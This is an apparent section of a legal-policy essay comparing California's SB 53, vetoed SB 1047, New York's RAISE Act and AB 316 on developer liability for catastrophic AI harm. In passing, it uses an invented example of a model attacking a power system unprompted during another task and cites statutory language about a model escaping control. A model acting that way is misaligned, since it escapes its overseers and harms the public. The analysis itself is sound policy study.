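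Under SB 53, frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, whatever their revenue, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours but covered more events. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

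The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody was hurt, when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section.

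Employees who assess or manage these risks can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. They can also recover attorney's fees and ask for a temporary court order. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

The phrase "due care" appears once, in the opening findings. The Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A finding imposes no duty, but a victim could quote it to a judge weighing the *Rowland* factors. The developer would answer that legislators mentioned care and then left it out of the rules. Another clause preserves all duties and remedies under existing law, so section 1714 applies as it did before.

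SB 53 gives the developer in the invented case little reason to run the $20 million misuse test. If the developer promised the test in its framework and skipped it, the maximum penalty for that violation is $1 million, or 5% of the test's cost. If it never mentioned the test, skipping it would probably not violate SB 53. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have applied in both cases.

The attack on the power system might not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A hacker who directs the model step by step arguably provides that oversight. The July version covered models that could "conduct or assist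 in" a cyberattack, but legislators removed that wording before they passed the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York started much closer to SB 1047. The New York Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have required large developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before releasing a model, and would have banned any release that created such a risk. The bill did not use the phrase "reasonable care", but a judge deciding whether safeguards were appropriate or a risk was unreasonable would have asked much the same questions as in a negligence case.

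The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the release ban under the heading "Strict Liability". That label is too strong, because the ban covered only unreasonable risks and led to penalties, not compensation for whatever harm occurred. But like subdivision (c) of SB 1047, the ban left unclear whether a careful developer that misjudged the danger would have broken it.

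Under the original act, harm that another person inflicted using a model would also have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and a better design, security measure or protocol could have prevented or reduced the harm. Negligence law has similar tests but usually requires a crime to be foreseeable, not probable, so on this point the act would have required less of developers than many courts do. For example, a developer could have argued that an attack with a 3% chance of happening was not a probable consequence of its activities.

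The Legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," she wrote in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

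That version, the New York Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 closely and copies its finding about due care. It drops the safeguards duty, the release ban, the test for other people's crimes and the explicit power to seek injunctions. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists injunctions among the remedies, but the bill's section on violations provides only for penalties.

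New York is stricter than California in a few ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with it or pay $1,000 a day. But the act has no whistleblower protections. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

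| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None | Appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| What triggers a penalty | For developers, a violation that causes harm or imminent danger | A missing document, misleading statement, unreported incident or broken framework | Any breach of the developer's duties | As in SB 53, or failing to register |
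| Who can enforce it | Attorney General; employees, for retaliation | Attorney General; employees, for retaliation | Attorney General | Attorney General; financial regulator, for registration |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Injunction before harm | Yes | Not mentioned, except for employees | Yes | Not mentioned |
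| Other law | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved; no private right of action | Preserved; no private right of action |

The missing injunctions matter less than the table suggests. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General seek an order against any unlawful business practice, which should include breaking a framework that a statute requires the developer to follow. But the order could not require more care than the developer had promised.

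### AB 316

Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom signed AB 316, which applies in ordinary tort suits. The bill, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, had passed its final Assembly vote 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The law, codified as the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers suits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and it has no size threshold.

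Suppose the model in the invented case attacks the power system without being told to while carrying out another task. AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the model's own decision, like a stranger's crime, broke the causal link between the skipped test and the injuries. The victims still have to prove every element of negligence, and the developer can still show that it took every sensible precaution. If a criminal directs the model, AB 316 changes very little, because the developer will blame the criminal rather than the model.

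TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would use the bill to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted section expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. Courts may still find it hard to separate what the section allows from what it bars, because "nobody could have foreseen that the model would do this" and "the model did this by itself" can describe the same event.

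The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant had yet succeeded with the defense the bill forbids, so the ban is a small change in the law. The committee's main example was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about a bereavement fare. The airline lost and paid about $812.

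The committee's staff also wrote that potential liability for negligent design, testing or deployment gives companies a reason to invest in safety, and added, "This is the state of the law currently." Their official analysis thus made the same claim Wiener had made in July 2024. The bill depended on the same assumption, since barring a defense would have little point if nobody could bring the claim. Neither the staff nor the bill addressed how far the duty extends when a criminal misuses a model.

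### Why the duty disappeared

If SB 1047's duty of care only restated tort law, dropping it should have changed very little. That is roughly true for people injured by a model, who can still sue under section 1714, although they can no longer argue that legislators had recognized a duty to guard against criminals. The state lost more, because tort law gives the Attorney General little to act on before an injury, and SB 53 allows claims only about documents, statements and promises.

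The industry's behavior suggests that companies thought the duty added something. Transformer described liability as SB 1047's most controversial provision and reported that, once it was dropped, critics complained instead about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Companies rarely fight a rule that changes nothing, but they may well fight one that makes their existing obligations easier to enforce without adding to them. So while the opposition is good evidence that developers expected SB 1047 to burden them, it is poor evidence that the bill would have required more care than negligence law does.

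Legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care, the part of SB 1047 closest to existing law. They kept the requirements to publish a plan, follow it exactly and report incidents by a deadline, which were much further from existing law. If they had thought the duty redundant, they could have left it in without expecting it to add any burden. They also cut requirements that nobody had called existing law, such as yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. They seem to have removed whatever provoked the most resistance, whether or not it was already law.

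Wharton's *SB 53* offers two explanations for the shift. One is that many people who work on AI governance think lawsuits after the fact are too weak a response to catastrophic risk, so prevention has to come first. This fits poorly, because SB 1047 was largely preventive and SB 53 dropped many of the preventive parts too. The other, that Wiener made concessions to get a bill signed, has better support. In September 2025 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, though the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were still listed as opponents.

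Newsom's veto message does less to explain why legislators dropped the duty of care. He had objected to rules based on the size of a model and had not mentioned liability, yet SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test. His working group, which set the agenda for SB 53 and largely ignored liability, probably had more influence.

Both houses of New York's legislature passed a safeguards duty and a release ban, then agreed with the governor to remove them without a veto. Since legislators had passed the duty, they evidently had not concluded that tort law made it unnecessary. The final text brought New York into line with California at a time when the White House was trying to limit state AI laws, so the omission of a reasonable care duty is not independent evidence of the duty's value. Bargaining explains the omission in both states without anyone having decided whether the duty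 was redundant.

### Frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

Courts may still hold developers to a standard of reasonable care. Transformer pointed out that judges and juries could later use published safety policies to decide what the industry standard is. SB 53 makes this easier for victims, because the Legislature declared in its findings that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice". A developer whose framework omits a test that its rivals describe will have the same trouble with a jury as it would have had under SB 1047.

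A developer's failure to follow its own framework would be stronger evidence still. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but no clause bars plaintiffs from relying on the law in private suits. A victim could therefore argue that the developer broke a safety statute and ask the court to presume negligence. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a disclosure law and was not meant to prevent attacks on power stations. The act's stated aim of creating "more transparency" supports the developer, but its requirement that developers follow their frameworks supports the victim, as does its finding that the act aims to address catastrophic risk.

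This indirect effect could matter more than the penalty. If better evidence added $120 million to the expected judgment after an attack, as in the earlier example, and the chance of an attack were 3%, the developer's expected costs before release would rise by $3.6 million. That is more than three times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Frameworks could also lower the standard of care, because SB 53 has no general duty that would discourage a company from promising little. Weil and Arnold note that developers can already cite compliance with best practices as evidence of reasonable care, and if every framework is vague, those practices will be easy to follow. A jury could still find the whole industry careless, but victims would have to show what a better plan would have contained.

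### Proposals in 2026

Some states have begun to restore pieces of SB 1047. Illinois legislators passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the act as modeled on the California and New York laws. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) explains that the act adds the yearly independent audits that California had dropped. The audits examine developers' safety practices but do not impose a duty to take care.

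The New York Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would go further by requiring the new state office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That would bring back a version of the safeguards duty, with a regulator instead of a jury deciding what is unreasonable. The bill went to the Senate's Internet and Technology committee and lapses at the end of December 2026 unless the Legislature passes it.

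Other proposals would reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits. California's SB 813, which was in the Senate Appropriations Committee in June 2025, would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for developers whose models a state-approved private body had certified. Victims must already prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption's effect there would depend on how much evidence a court required to overcome it. It could matter more in a product liability case, where victims need not prove carelessness. Weil and Arnold argue that protecting companies in exchange for light requirements such as transparency would be historically unusual and would greatly reduce their incentive to take precautions beyond those required.

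A House Democrat has released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risk. *The Frontier Act*, from the Office of Representative Trahan, uses definitions close to those in SB 53, but would count the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

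A Trump administration executive order threatens states that regulate AI with Justice Department lawsuits and reduced broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. Six months later, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found more states legislating. The order is also a poor tool against the older duty of care in section 1714, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute and section 1714 is not an AI law.
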